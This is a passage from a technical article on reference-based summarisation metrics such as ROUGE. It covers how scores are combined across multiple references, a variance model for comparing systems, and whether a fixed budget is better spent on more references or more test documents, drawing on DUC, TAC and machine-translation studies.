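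The case for taking the maximum rather than the average is weaker for these metrics than for ROUGE, because they already allow for much of the difference in wording. A later section covers measurements of how stable each metric's rankings are under the two rules.

### Why maximum scores rise with the number of references

Adding a reference raises the maximum score if the summary scores higher against the new reference than against any earlier one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average can rise or fall, but its expected value stays the same if the new reference comes from the same kind of writer as the others.

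The bridge example shows how much this can matter. The table gives the ROUGE-1 recall one would get on average by drawing one, two or three of the references at random:

| References used | A, maximum | B, maximum | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Candidate A's score nearly doubles although its text is unchanged, while B's barely rises. B is ahead on average with one reference, but A is ahead with two or more. How much a score rises depends on how unevenly the candidate matches the references, so no fixed correction can convert a maximum score for two references into one for four. Maximum scores from two papers that use different numbers of references therefore do not measure the same thing, even if the documents and software are the same. The problem can also arise within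 one test set. Most, but not all, of the 489 DUC 2004 documents that Casola and colleagues used have four references, and documents with fewer references tend to get lower maximum scores.

### The leave-one-out procedure

Researchers often want to score people on the same scale as systems. Usually the only human summaries they have are the references, and a reference compared with itself scores 1, so they remove each person's summary from the reference set before scoring it. This leaves k − 1 references for the person and k for the system, which gives the system an unfair advantage when the score is the maximum over the references.

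Lin's solution is a *leave-one-out* or *jackknife* procedure. The ROUGE program leaves out the first reference and scores the system's summary against the best match among the rest. It puts the first reference back, leaves out the second, and so on until it has left out each one once. The final score is the mean of the k results:

$$\text{ROUGE}_{\text{jack}}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{i \neq j}\ \text{ROUGE}(c, r_i)$$

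The human score is the mean over the k people, each scored against the other k − 1. Candidates and people are now both scored against k − 1 references at a time. In the bridge example, the leave-one-out score is 0.59 for candidate A and 0.44 for candidate B, as in the two-reference row of the table above. The three people score 0.22, 0.33 and 0.30 against each other, for an average of 0.29. Both candidates score higher than the people, as expected, since the candidates consist almost entirely of words from the references.

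With two references, each round of the procedure leaves only one, so there is no maximum to take and the result is the average of the two scores. With one reference, none remains, so a single-reference benchmark has no human score for comparison. Under the average rule, the procedure changes nothing because it leaves out each reference equally often.

Lin notes that the procedure is unnecessary when the only aim is to compare systems, but his package applies it to all ROUGE scores. The software that Casola and colleagues used also applies it whenever there is more than one reference. Their maximum scores for k references are therefore averages of the maxima over sets of k − 1 references. These scores still cannot fall as k grows, but the gain from a kth reference appears only when there are k + 1.

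### Why no summary can reach 100%

Under the plain maximum, a candidate can score 1 by copying one of the references. Schluter (2017) points out in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* that under the average, it can score 1 only if all the references contain exactly the same n-grams. The average is 1 only if the candidate scores 1 against every reference, and an F1 of 1 means that the candidate and the reference contain the same n-grams the same number of times. Two references that both match the candidate in this way must also match each other.

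If only recall counted, a summary could score perfectly against every reference by including all of them, but a length limit prevents this. Schluter gives the example of one set of articles from DUC 2004, where summaries could be about 100 words long. Once endings such as "-ed" and "-s" are removed, a single reference contains around 60 different words, and the four references together contain around 160. Of those 160 words, 136 are missing from at least one reference. A 100-word summary has no room for all 160, and most of the words it does include match only some of the references.

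In the bridge example, the highest possible pooled recall for an eight-word summary is 13/28, or 0.46. The three references contain 28 words in total, and the best eight words to choose are "the" and "bridge" (three matches each), "shut" (two) and any five words that only one writer used (one each). Candidate B's 0.43 is therefore only one match short of the maximum, though it is low on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pyramid method adjusts for this by dividing by the best attainable total, but ROUGE does not. Under ROUGE, summaries can therefore score higher on a document whose reference writers agreed than on one whose writers disagreed, and a low average may reflect the references as much as the systems.

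Schluter measured how far the practical limit lies from 100%. An algorithm with access to the references built summaries from sentences in the DUC 2004 articles, adding at each step the sentence that raised ROUGE the most. On a 100-point scale, its summaries reached a ROUGE-1 of 50.5, and a version that aimed at ROUGE-2 reached a ROUGE-2 of 19.6. The same algorithm reached a ROUGE-1 of 64 on Wikipedia articles and 84 on court judgments, which have one reference per document. Those summaries were also much longer, at 335 and 805 words, so the number of references explains only part of the gap.

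People score lower still, with one DUC 2004 reference getting 39.9 on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2 when scored against the other three. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues used data from the same task to score twelve programs that build summaries from sentences in the articles. The best reached 39.8 on ROUGE-1, and another reached 9.8 on ROUGE-2. The human and program scores are probably this close because a person who writes a good summary in their own words gets little credit for it when the other three people chose different words and facts. It is less plausible that programs had matched professional assessors by copying sentences. The two papers may differ in details of the data, since Schluter describes 30 sets of articles and Hong and colleagues 50, but the average rule at least makes the comparison roughly fair, because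 a person scored against three references and a program scored against four have the same expected average for summaries of the same quality.

### When extra references hurt

Lin cites an early experiment on summaries of speech as evidence that using many references can be "counterproductive" when the metric treats anything a person wrote as equally correct, ignoring what the references have in common.

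Hori, Hori and Furui, in *Evaluation Method for Automatic Speech Summarization*, took 50 sentences from Japanese television news. For each sentence, 25 people each wrote a summary by deleting words until about 40% were left. Nine versions of an automatic system did the same with the output of speech recognition. Ten judges then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the nine automatic summaries and one human summary of each sentence.

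One of the metrics they tested, summarisation accuracy, merges all the references into a network of words. Each link in the network joins two words that at least one person put next to each other, and any path from the beginning to the end counts as a correct answer. The metric finds the path closest to the candidate and subtracts a penalty for each word that the candidate adds, omits or replaces. Hori, Hirao and Isozaki, in *Evaluation Measures Considering Sentence Concatenation for Automatic Summarization*, illustrate it with five summaries of the sentence "The beautiful cherry blossoms in Japan bloom in spring":

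- The cherry blossoms in Japan
- cherry blossoms in Japan bloom
- beautiful cherry bloom in spring
- beautiful cherry blossoms in spring
- The beautiful cherry blossoms bloom

Nobody wrote "cherry blossoms bloom in spring", but it scores 100% because every link in it comes from at least one reference. That is sensible here. However, each new reference adds links, and with enough references almost any string of words from the original sentence lies close to some path. In the experiment on news sentences, both summarisation accuracy and BLEU rose steadily as the number of references increased.

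The researchers' remedy was to multiply the accuracy by a weight that reflects how many people support the path:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\prod_{m=2}^{M}\frac{C(v_{m-1}, v_m)}{H}\right)^{\frac{1}{M-1}}$$

H is the number of people, M is the number of words in the path, and C(v_{m−1}, v_m) is the number of people who put word m directly after word m − 1. The weight is the geometric mean of the share of people who used each link. In "cherry blossoms bloom in spring", the four links were used by four, one, one and two of the five people, which gives a weight of 0.34. In "beautiful cherry blossoms in spring", they were used by three, four, three and two, which gives 0.58. The unweighted metric gives both a perfect score.

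The weighted scores stayed level with three or more references. They also followed the judges' ratings well for any number of references, which the researchers report as an advantage over BLEU and the unweighted metric. A rise in scores does no harm if every system gains equally, but a large network contains a path close to almost any summary, so poor summaries can gain more than good ones.

The experiment is small, since each correlation with the judges is computed from ten kinds of summary, one of them human. People who may only delete words also produce much more similar summaries than people who write freely, so a network of freely written references would look quite different. The result supports the claim that a rule which accepts whatever any one person wrote becomes more lenient as people are added, which is narrower than the claim that more references can hurt. BLEU and the maximum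 are both rules of this kind.

Hori, Hirao and Isozaki compare the weighted metric directly with the maximum. Their "nearest" accuracy scores a candidate against the single most similar reference. They argue that this would be the right approach if one could collect every acceptable summary, but that with a limited collection the nearest reference may still be the wrong target. On the news sentences, the weighted metric correlated best with the judges' assessments. In this version they also divide the weight by that of the best-supported path, which removes the ceiling problem as the Pyramid method does.

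### What the software does, and what papers leave out

Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, lets the user choose how to combine the scores. Schluter lists the full settings used, as do Hong and colleagues, and both lists include "-f A". Schluter describes the result as the average of the scores against the individual references and calls averaging standard practice. Casola and colleagues used the SacreROUGE package, which has a setting for "max" or "average", and they report both. If a paper reports ROUGE without naming the rule, its scores may therefore be maximums or averages, even though it probably cites Lin's paper, which describes the maximum and the pooled formula.

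Few papers give enough detail to show how they combined scores. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that compute ROUGE and found that only 5% list the settings and only 35% name the software. Of the citations that name a package, 76% point to one that produces wrong scores. To identify these packages, Grusky compared 17 common ones with Lin's own program, ROUGE-1.5.5, on about 13,000 news summaries. The only one that passed was the part of SacreROUGE that runs Lin's program, and SacreROUGE also includes a faulty rewrite with the same name.

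Grusky's tests used one reference per article, and he notes that many of the packages don't support several. Researchers who use such a package on a multi-reference dataset have to combine the scores in their own code. Readers can't see the rule they used unless they state it in the paper or release the code. Of the papers Grusky reviewed, 33% released code, and 12% released code that included the ROUGE evaluation.

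Settings unrelated to references already change scores by more than the differences that papers report. Grusky found that removing word endings before matching raised the ROUGE-1 score of a simple baseline on CNN/DailyMail by 1.7 points, while the five best systems differed by 0.5 points on average. Hong and colleagues found three published ROUGE-1 scores for the best system of DUC 2004: 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8. That 8.3-point range is almost twice the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst of the twelve systems they scored with identical settings. They attribute such discrepancies to choices about length limits, word endings and function words. The rule for combining references is another such choice, and changing it in the bridge example moves candidate A's score from 0.40 to 0.78.

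Scores combined in different ways are not directly comparable, even within one paper. Casola and colleagues report that the human summaries of 100 news articles in the SummEval dataset, each scored against the others, average 28.5 on ROUGE-L. Elsewhere in the paper, four language models score between 31.6 and 32.8 on the same articles. The human figure is an average over the references and the models' figures are maxima, as the paper states in both places. Taking the maximum would have raised the human score too, so the gap of three or four points doesn't show that the models outscore people.

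## How the choice of reference becomes error in a comparison of systems

Even if researchers score two systems with the same software and the same combining rule, the gap between the scores depends partly on who wrote the references. A small statistical model shows how large this effect is likely to be and which ways of enlarging a test set reduce it.

### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose that several systems summarise the same n documents, that each document has its own k references, and that a metric compares every summary with one reference at a time. The score of system i on document j against reference l is then

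$$X_{ijl} = \mu + s_i + d_j + r_{jl} + u_{ij} + v_{ijl} + e_{ijl}$$

Here μ is the average of all scores, and each of the other terms is a deviation that averages to zero:

- s_i is the *system effect*, or how far system i lies above or below the average system.
- d_j is the *document effect*, or how high scores run on document j for all systems.
- r_jl is the *reference effect*, or how high scores run against this reference for all systems. A harsh reference has a negative value.
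- u_ij is the *system-by-document interaction*. It is positive if system i does better on document j than its general level and the document's ease would predict.
- v_ijl is the *system-by-reference interaction*. It is positive if system i's summary happens to resemble this reference unusually closely.
- e_ijl is noise.

ROUGE itself adds no noise. A system that writes a different summary on each run does add some, but ROUGE compares the same summary with all k references, so that randomness behaves like part of u.

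The document effect can be very large. In *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire*, Nenkova (2005) fitted a simpler version of the model to the DUC coverage scores, which are assessors' judgements of how much of a reference a summary conveys. In 2004 the average coverage was 0.49 for a set of articles on a suicide bombing in a Jerusalem market and 0.10 for a set on North Korea's nuclear programme. Her model has only an average, a system effect, a document effect and noise, so the noise term includes both interactions, which are the terms that matter for comparing systems.

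### What cancels and what remains

The bridge sentences show the difference between a harsh reference and one that happens to suit a particular system. The table gives ROUGE-1 F1 for the two rival candidates against the three references:

| Reference | "the council closed the old bridge for repairs" | "officials shut the bridge so engineers can fix it" | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the council's closure | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.52 | +0.60 |
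| 2, the officials and engineers | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.53 | −0.62 |
| 3, the detours | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

The third reference's average score is little more than half that of the others, but it does little to separate the candidates. The first two have almost the same average, so they would look interchangeable by that measure alone, yet they produce opposite winners by a wide margin.

Subtracting the score of system B from that of system A, on the same document and against the same reference, gives

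$$X_{Ajl} - X_{Bjl} = (s_A - s_B) + (u_{Aj} - u_{Bj}) + (v_{Ajl} - v_{Bjl}) + (e_{Ajl} - e_{Bjl})$$

Subtracting one system's score from another's removes the document effect and the reference effect, because both scores contain them. NIST relied on the same cancellation when it had one assessor judge all the summaries of a document set, so that a strict assessor lowered every system's score equally. Harman and Over note that this fails when an assessor is stricter with some systems than with others.

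Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2011), in *Ranking Human and Machine Summarization Systems*, compared all 2,145 pairs of the people and programs in TAC 2008. A test that compared ROUGE-2 scores document by document found a significant difference in 1,453 pairs, compared with 1,243 for a test that ignored which document each score came from.

### The variance of an average gap

Two variances describe what is left. Let a be the variance of u_Aj − u_Bj, the part tied to documents, and let b be the variance of v_Ajl − v_Bjl plus any noise, the part tied to references. Under average scoring, the k references of one document all share the same u, so averaging over them leaves a unchanged. The v terms differ from one reference to the next, and averaging k of them reduces b to b/k. The gap on one document therefore has variance a + b/k. Averaging over n independent documents divides the whole by n:

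$$\text{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(a + \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured gap and the gap we would find with unlimited documents and references of the same kind. Adding documents shrinks both parts of the variance, but adding references shrinks only the second.

The formula assumes that the documents are a random sample of the texts that the conclusion is about, which would not hold if several articles covered one event. It also assumes that the references for a document are independent draws from the same population of writers, and that different documents have different writers, or at least writers whose references don't consistently favor one system. Documents may differ in how much their references vary, in which case a and b are averages over documents. Both values depend on which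 two systems are compared. For example, two versions of one program write similar summaries, so a reference that suits one suits the other, and b is small. If the interactions of two systems are unrelated and equally variable, a is twice the variance of u, and b is twice the variance of v.

Some invented values show the sizes involved. Take scores between 0 and 1, with a = 0.010, b = 0.015 and n = 100 documents:

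| References per document | Part from documents, a/n | Part from references, b/(kn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000100 | 0.000150 | 0.0158 |
| 2 | 0.000100 | 0.000075 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 0.000100 | 0.000038 | 0.0117 |
| 10 | 0.000100 | 0.000015 | 0.0107 |
| unlimited | 0.000100 | 0 | 0.0100 |

With 100 test documents, the measured gap between two systems has a standard error of 1.58 points on ROUGE's usual 100-point scale if each document has one reference, and 1.17 points if each has four. Adding more references cannot bring it below 1 point. If system A is truly better by 2 points and the measured gap is normally distributed, system B will still score higher in about 10% of test sets with one reference per document, 4% with four and 2% with unlimited references.

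Another research group might keep the same 100 documents and summaries but collect a new reference for each document. Only the reference part would then change, and the difference between the two groups' measured gaps would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.00015), or 1.7 points. Casola and colleagues did nearly this when they redrew the references at random. Two rankings based on one reference per document had only a very weak to moderate correlation under ROUGE and BLEU, and for some pairs of draws the correlation was negative. This is direct evidence of a system-by-reference interaction, because references that differed only in harshness would leave the order of the systems unchanged.

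Other measurements agree with how the formula depends on n and k. When Deutsch and colleagues moved from the articles with human ratings to the full test sets, the variance of the systems' automatic scores fell by around 99%. For CNN/DailyMail, the number of articles rose from 100 to 11,490, which would reduce a variance proportional to 1/n by 99.1%.

In *Evaluation of automatic summaries*, Owczarzak and Dang (2009) varied k by drawing one, two or three of the four references for each TAC 2008 topic, and correlated the systems' ROUGE-2 scores with assessors' ratings of overall responsiveness. For the main summaries, the correlation averaged 0.803 with one reference, 0.820 with two and 0.826 with three, and it was 0.830 with all four. The gains of 0.017, 0.006 and 0.004 are in a ratio of about 6 : 2 : 1.4, and the successive drops in b/k are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. A correlation with human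 ratings is not a variance, so the match can only be rough.

### Maximum and pooled scores

The derivation holds only if each system's score is a plain average over references. Under the maximum rule, two systems can take their scores from different references, so the harshness of a reference no longer cancels exactly. The variance also falls more slowly as references are added. If a summary's scores against its references were independent and normally distributed, the average of four would have a quarter of the variance of a single score, but the highest of four would have about half. The expected gap between the systems also changes as k grows, as it did in the bridge example, and the formula has no term for this change.

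Pooled recall comes closer to fitting the formula. Its length weights are the same for every system, so reference effects still cancel, but unequal lengths reduce the benefit of an extra reference. With a 10-word and a 40-word reference, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and b shrinks to (0.2² + 0.8²)b = 0.68b instead of 0.50b. The two references reduce the error about as much as one and a half references of equal length would. If all the references have the same length, the formula applies unchanged.

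### The theory behind the model

This way of splitting error comes from *generalizability theory*, a branch of educational testing. Classical test theory, which supplied the reliability coefficient, combines all sources of error in a score into a single term. Brennan explains how to separate these sources in *Generalizability Theory* (1992). His running example is a writing test in which people answer essay prompts and raters mark the answers. The people correspond to systems, the prompts to documents and the raters to references.

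In one version of the test, each prompt has its own raters, just as each document has its own references. Brennan's invented values are 0.15 for the interaction between person and prompt and 0.16 for the interaction between person and rater within a prompt. With three prompts and two raters for each, the error variance of a person's average is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(0.15 + \frac{0.16}{2}\right) = 0.077$$

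This has the same form as the formula for the gap between systems, except that a gap involves two averages and so has twice the error.

The theory also distinguishes *relative* error, which affects comparisons between people, from *absolute* error, which affects the scores themselves. Absolute error includes the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the raters, but relative error includes only interactions that involve the person. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits ratings into 31 effects and likewise counts only interactions with the person towards relative error.

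Researchers in information retrieval applied the theory to a problem closer to summarisation, comparing search engines on fixed sets of queries. In *Test theory for assessing IR test collections* (2007), Bodoff and Li proposed using the theory to estimate how reliable a test collection will be before it is built, and to decide whether to spend money on more queries or on more people to judge the results.

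The documentation of gt4ireval, a software package for reliability calculations, gives an example with data from TREC-3, a shared evaluation of search engines. The variance is 0.0281 for queries, 0.0102 for the interaction of system and query, and only 0.0028 for systems. The query variance is the largest, but it cancels when systems are compared on the same queries. With 50 queries, the reliability is 0.93 for comparing systems but 0.79 for their absolute scores. Reaching 0.95 would take an estimated 69 queries for comparisons and 259 for absolute scores.

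### An estimate from DUC 2003

The TREC-3 figures include nothing equivalent to reference summaries, but Harman and Over analyzed a DUC 2003 task that used them. Each of the task's 30 document sets had four references written by different people, and each writer judged how well all the summaries covered their own reference. The published analysis splits the variation in these coverage scores by judge, system, document set and the interactions between pairs of these factors.

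The *mean square* of an effect is its total squared variation divided by its number of independent comparisons. It is 0.0107 for the system-by-document interaction and 0.0029 for the residual, the variation that the other terms don't explain. The residual includes the system-by-reference interaction and inconsistency in the judging. With four references per set, the system-by-document mean square should equal the residual mean square plus four times the variance of u. That gives variances of about 0.0019 for u and 0.0029 for v, or a = 0.0039 and b = 0.0058 for a typical pair of systems.

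The ratio of b to a is about 1.5, the same as in the invented example. With 30 document sets, the standard error of a gap is about 0.018 with one reference and 0.013 with four. By the same calculation, the systems' underlying averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.026, so the reliability of a comparison is roughly 0.81 with one reference and 0.89 with four.

These estimates imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the system averages from two single-reference sets on the same documents. As a check, Harman and Over's six observed correlations, a separate result in the same paper, range from 0.79 to 0.90. Slightly lower values are expected because they used each system's median score, which is usually noisier than its average.

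Harman and Over took the steady rankings as a sign that references and systems interact very little, and described the interactions they modelled as about the size of the residual. But the residual contains most of the interaction between references and systems. The estimates suggest that the effect was considerable on a single document set and that averaging over 30 sets hid most of it. In DUC 2001, where 12 systems were scored on only 20 document sets, the correlation between two reference sets was 0.64.

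Coverage is a human judgement, so these values do not transfer directly to ROUGE. Part of the 0.0029 comes from judges applying their own standards inconsistently, which a formula does not do. But ROUGE scores also vary with differences in wording, which should make b larger. The ratio of 1.5 is one plausible value from one task with 2003 systems.

### Habits that all the references share

So far v has averaged to zero, so the model has covered only random reference error. If all the references come from one source and share a habit, v also has a constant part for each system. Call it w. The expected gap is then no longer s_A − s_B but

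$$(s_A - s_B) + (w_A - w_B)$$

The second bracket is systematic reference bias. It contains neither n nor k, so adding more documents, or more references from the same source, cannot reduce it.

Suppose that the people who write the references for a news test set always open with the article's first sentence, the *lead*, copied word for word. Each reference has 60 words, 20 of them from the lead. System L also copies the lead. System M states the main point in its own words, which happen to include 14 of the lead's 20. Otherwise the two match the references equally well, and readers find their summaries equally good. On every document L scores higher on ROUGE-1 recall by 6/60, or 0.10. A second or tenth reference from the same writers opens with the same 20 words, so it gives L the same advantage again. With the invented values of a and b from before:

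| Test set | True gap in quality | Expected gap in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents, 1 reference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0158 |
| 100 documents, 4 references | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0117 |
| 10,000 documents, 1 reference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0016 |

Resampling the documents does not remove the bias either. Each document is resampled together with its reference, so the method captures random reference error, but a habit shared by the references remains in every resampled test set.

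Copying the lead scored well in the shared evaluations. Nenkova reports that no system significantly outperformed the first 100 words of the article in the single-document tasks of 2001 and 2002. *DUC in context*, a review of the evaluations from 2001 to 2006, also found that automatic summaries seldom beat simple baselines based on the structure of news articles. Journalists put the most important facts first, so a summary that copies them may deserve its score, and these results do not prove bias. Most of the human summarisers in 2002 also scored significantly higher than the baseline, so the assessors were not simply rewarding copied leads. But it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the baseline's success came from quality and how much from a shared habit, because both raise the score.

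When a few people write all the references, the error falls between these two kinds. A writer's leaning towards one system's style averages out over many writers, but not over many documents whose references come from the same writer. In Brennan's example, the error variance rises from 0.077 to 0.09 if the same two raters mark every prompt, because each rater's leaning towards particular people (a variance of 0.04) recurs on every prompt. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of prompts from three to six should raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.85, but it reaches only 0.82 because the two raters stay the same.

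In the DUC 2003 data, such personal leanings were too small to detect. The interaction between judge and system had a p-value of 0.29, so chance alone would often produce one as large, although the paper's text calls it significant. This is reassuring about differences among the ten assessors, but the test cannot detect habits common to all ten, who worked under the same instructions for the same organisation.

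Reducing the effect of a shared habit requires adding references from a source that does not have it. If half of the references in the lead-sentence example opened in some other way and favored neither system, the expected gap under average scoring would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Under the maximum rule it might hardly fall, because system L's score could still come from the references that begin with the lead.

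## More references or more documents

Adding documents or references to a test set makes a score gap more precise, but people have to be paid to write the references. The formula for the variance of an average gap, (a + b/k)/n, shows how to divide a budget between documents and references.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose first that documents are free and only references cost money. This is nearly true of news articles, which researchers can collect by the thousand. A budget for R references then covers n = R/k documents, and the variance becomes

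$$\frac{k}{R}\left(a + \frac{b}{k}\right) = \frac{ka + b}{R}$$

The variance from references, b/R, depends only on the total number of references. The variance from documents, ka/R, grows with k, because more references per document mean fewer documents. The total variance is therefore always smallest at k = 1.

Take the invented values from before, a = 0.010 and b = 0.015. With 400 references, one could cover 100 documents four times, for a standard error of 1.17 points, or 400 documents once, for 0.79 points. A single-reference test set matches the 1.17 points with only 182 documents, which is less than half the writing. In general, n documents with k references each are worth as much as

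$$n_1 = n\,\frac{a + b}{a + b/k}$$

documents with one reference. Even unlimited references on 100 documents are worth no more than 250 documents with one.

Documents often do cost something, though. Someone may have to assemble them, run every system on them and collect human ratings of the results. At TAC 2008, according to Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, the evaluation covered 58 systems on 48 topics, and each new topic would have meant 58 more summaries to rate. Let c_d be the cost of a document before anyone writes a reference for it, and c_r the cost of one reference. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_d + k c_r) documents, and the variance is

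$$\frac{1}{B}\left(a c_d + b c_r + k\,a c_r + \frac{b c_d}{k}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{b\,c_d}{a\,c_r}}$$

Since k must be a whole number, going from k to k + 1 references lowers the variance for a fixed budget if b c_d/(a c_r) is greater than k(k + 1). With b/a = 1.5, a second reference is worth adding if a document costs more than 1.33 times as much as a reference, a third if it costs more than 4 times as much, and a fourth if it costs more than 8 times as much.

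The table gives the standard error of the gap, in points, for a budget equal to the price of 400 references (allowing fractions of a document):

| Cost of a document, in references | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.79** | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.70 |
| 1 | **1.12** | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.77 | **1.62** | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.29 | **2.19** | 2.40 |

The differences near the best value are small, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. Ten references per document is a poor choice in every row.

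The arithmetic treats all 400 references as independent, so it is too optimistic if a few people write them all. The same problem arises when people rate items instead of writing summaries. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another, and the number depended on how the simulation resampled raters and their ratings. Four metrics that needed 500 ratings under one scheme needed 2,500 under another.

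### How many documents an extra reference saves

The value of an extra reference depends on the ratio b/a, which researchers must estimate from data. Three experiments varied both the number of references and the amount of test material.

In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin varied both the number of documents and the number of references, using the 100-word summaries from DUC 2001, which had three references per text. He kept the 142 single documents and 26 document sets for which every participant had submitted a summary and NIST's assessors had judged all of them. He tested sample sizes from 1 to 136 documents with one, two and three references. For a sample size of 31, for example, he drew 31 of each system's summaries at random with replacement, averaged their ROUGE scores and the assessors' coverage scores, and correlated the two averages across systems. He repeated this 1,000 times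 to get a mean correlation and an interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

He then looked for the smallest sample at which ROUGE's correlation with the assessors was significant. For single documents, with 12 averages to correlate, a correlation has to exceed 0.576 to differ significantly from zero. Lin required the mean correlation to stay above 0.576 even after he subtracted half the width of the interval. For document sets the threshold was 0.532. One of his two metrics was ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs of words that occur in the same order with at most four words between them.

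| Texts needed | One reference | Three references |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, single documents | 86 | 71 |
| ROUGE-SU4, single documents | 86 | 66 |
| ROUGE-1, document sets | 10 | 9 |
| ROUGE-SU4, document sets | 18 | 13 |

By this measure, adding two references per document reduces the number of documents needed from 86 to between 66 and 71. It also more than doubles the number of references that must be written, from 86 to about 200.

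Lin tested only whether the correlation differs from zero, and a metric can pass that test while putting many systems in the wrong order, so 86 documents may not be enough to make a ranking reliable. At 86 documents the ROUGE-1 correlation averaged 0.78, but its interval was 0.39 wide, so values below 0.6 were plausible. At 136 documents the interval was 0.28 wide with one reference and 0.25 with three.

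Another problem is that the assessors compared summaries with a single reference, so their scores contained reference error that extra references for ROUGE could not remove. If ROUGE's single reference was the one the assessors had used, both sets of scores reflected that writer's peculiarities, which would make one reference look better than it is. Lin's experiment may therefore understate the value of extra references.

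His correlations for other tasks suggest when they help most. These are for ROUGE-2:

| Task | Texts | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2001, document sets | 30 | 0.55 | 0.59 (three) |
| DUC 2003, document sets | 30 | 0.69 | 0.79 (four) |
| DUC 2002, document sets | 60 | 0.83 | 0.88 (two) |
| DUC 2001, single documents | 149 | 0.84 | 0.87 (three) |
| DUC 2002, single documents | 295 | 0.99 | 0.99 (two) |

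On the ten-word summaries of DUC 2003, with 624 texts, four references did no better than one, which Lin attributed to the number of texts. The formula predicts such a pattern, since the reference part of the variance, b/(kn), is already small when n is large, and adding references reduces it little. However, the comparison is confounded, because the tasks with many texts also had a single short document to summarise, where writers have less to disagree about.

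Zhang and Vogel (2004) measured this more directly for machine translation in *Measuring Confidence Intervals for the Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics*. They used 100 Chinese documents (878 sentences), each with four English reference translations, and resampled the test set 2,000 times to find the 95% confidence interval of a system's score. With one reference and all the data, the interval extended about 2.1% of the score on either side. It was equally wide with two references and 80 to 90% of the data, three references and 70 to 80%, or four references and 60 to 70%. One more reference made up for losing 10 to 15% of the test data. Doubling the data narrowed the interval by about 30%, as expected for an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

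Using extra references in place of more test sentences takes more translations. The single-reference test set needs 878, while four references on 65% of the sentences need about 2,300. Zhang and Vogel concluded that more sentences with fewer references seemed more cost-effective. However, their figures are for one system's score, not the difference between two systems' scores. One system's score also varies with the difficulty of the documents. Extra references cannot reduce this variation, but it cancels when two systems translate the same sentences. Extra references may therefore be more or less useful for comparing systems than these figures suggest.

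The third experiment is closest to the question, because it used summaries and a human rating that involved no references. Owczarzak and Dang varied the references for the TAC 2008 topics, with the small gains for ROUGE-2 that the previous section described, and then kept all four references and varied the number of topics instead. The table shows the mean correlation with assessors' ratings of how well each summary met the request, for ROUGE-2 and for the manual Pyramid score:

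| | ROUGE-2 | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| 48 topics, 1 reference | 0.803 | 0.884 |
| 48 topics, 2 references | 0.820 | 0.894 |
| 48 topics, 3 references | 0.826 | 0.897 |
| 48 topics, 4 references | 0.830 | 0.900 |
| 36 topics, 4 references | 0.821 | 0.889 |
| 24 topics, 4 references | 0.804 | 0.868 |
| 12 topics, 4 references | 0.762 | 0.816 |
| 6 topics, 4 references | 0.690 | 0.727 |
| 1 topic, 4 references | 0.428 | 0.422 |

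The Pyramid score, like ROUGE-2, gained most from the second reference. Quadrupling the references from one to four raised ROUGE-2's correlation by 0.027, while quadrupling the topics from 12 to 48 raised it by 0.068. For the Pyramid score, the gains were 0.016 and 0.084.

In these rows, more topics also made up for fewer references per topic. ROUGE-2's correlation was nearly the same with 48 topics and one reference each (0.803) as with 24 topics and four references each (0.804), although the 48-topic setup used half as many references in total (48 instead of 96). The correlations were also close for the track's second set of summaries, which reported later news on each topic (0.886 and 0.888).

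Gains from extra topics almost stopped at 36, and Owczarzak and Dang suggest that TAC could have dropped a quarter of its topics without losing much stability. The gains levelled off partly because any 36 topics make up three quarters of the 48-topic pool, so their scores are bound to agree well with ratings based on all 48. Owczarzak and Dang add that a much larger pool might still bring improvement. Their check with separate topics is more informative. When they ranked the systems by Pyramid score on 24 topics and again on the other 24, the two rankings correlated at 0.85. When they kept all 48 topics and ranked the systems against one reference per topic, then against a different one, the correlation was 0.98.

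One can put the three experiments on a common scale by asking how many documents a test set with several references needs, as a share of what it would need with one:

| | 2 references | 3 references | 4 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, ROUGE-1 | – | 83% | – |
| Lin, ROUGE-SU4 | – | 77% | – |
| Zhang and Vogel | 80–90% | 70–80% | 60–70% |
| Owczarzak and Dang, ROUGE-2 | – | – | about 50% |
| Formula with b/a = 1.5 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
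| Break-even if only references cost money | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The experiments differ in metric, task and criterion, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But all of them are well above the break-even line, so the extra references required more writing than they saved.

### When more documents cannot replace references

The case for one reference rests on a formula that contains only random error. Some results from translation do not fit it. Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, correlated BLEU with a human ranking of systems that translated into Czech:

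| | 1 reference | 4 references |
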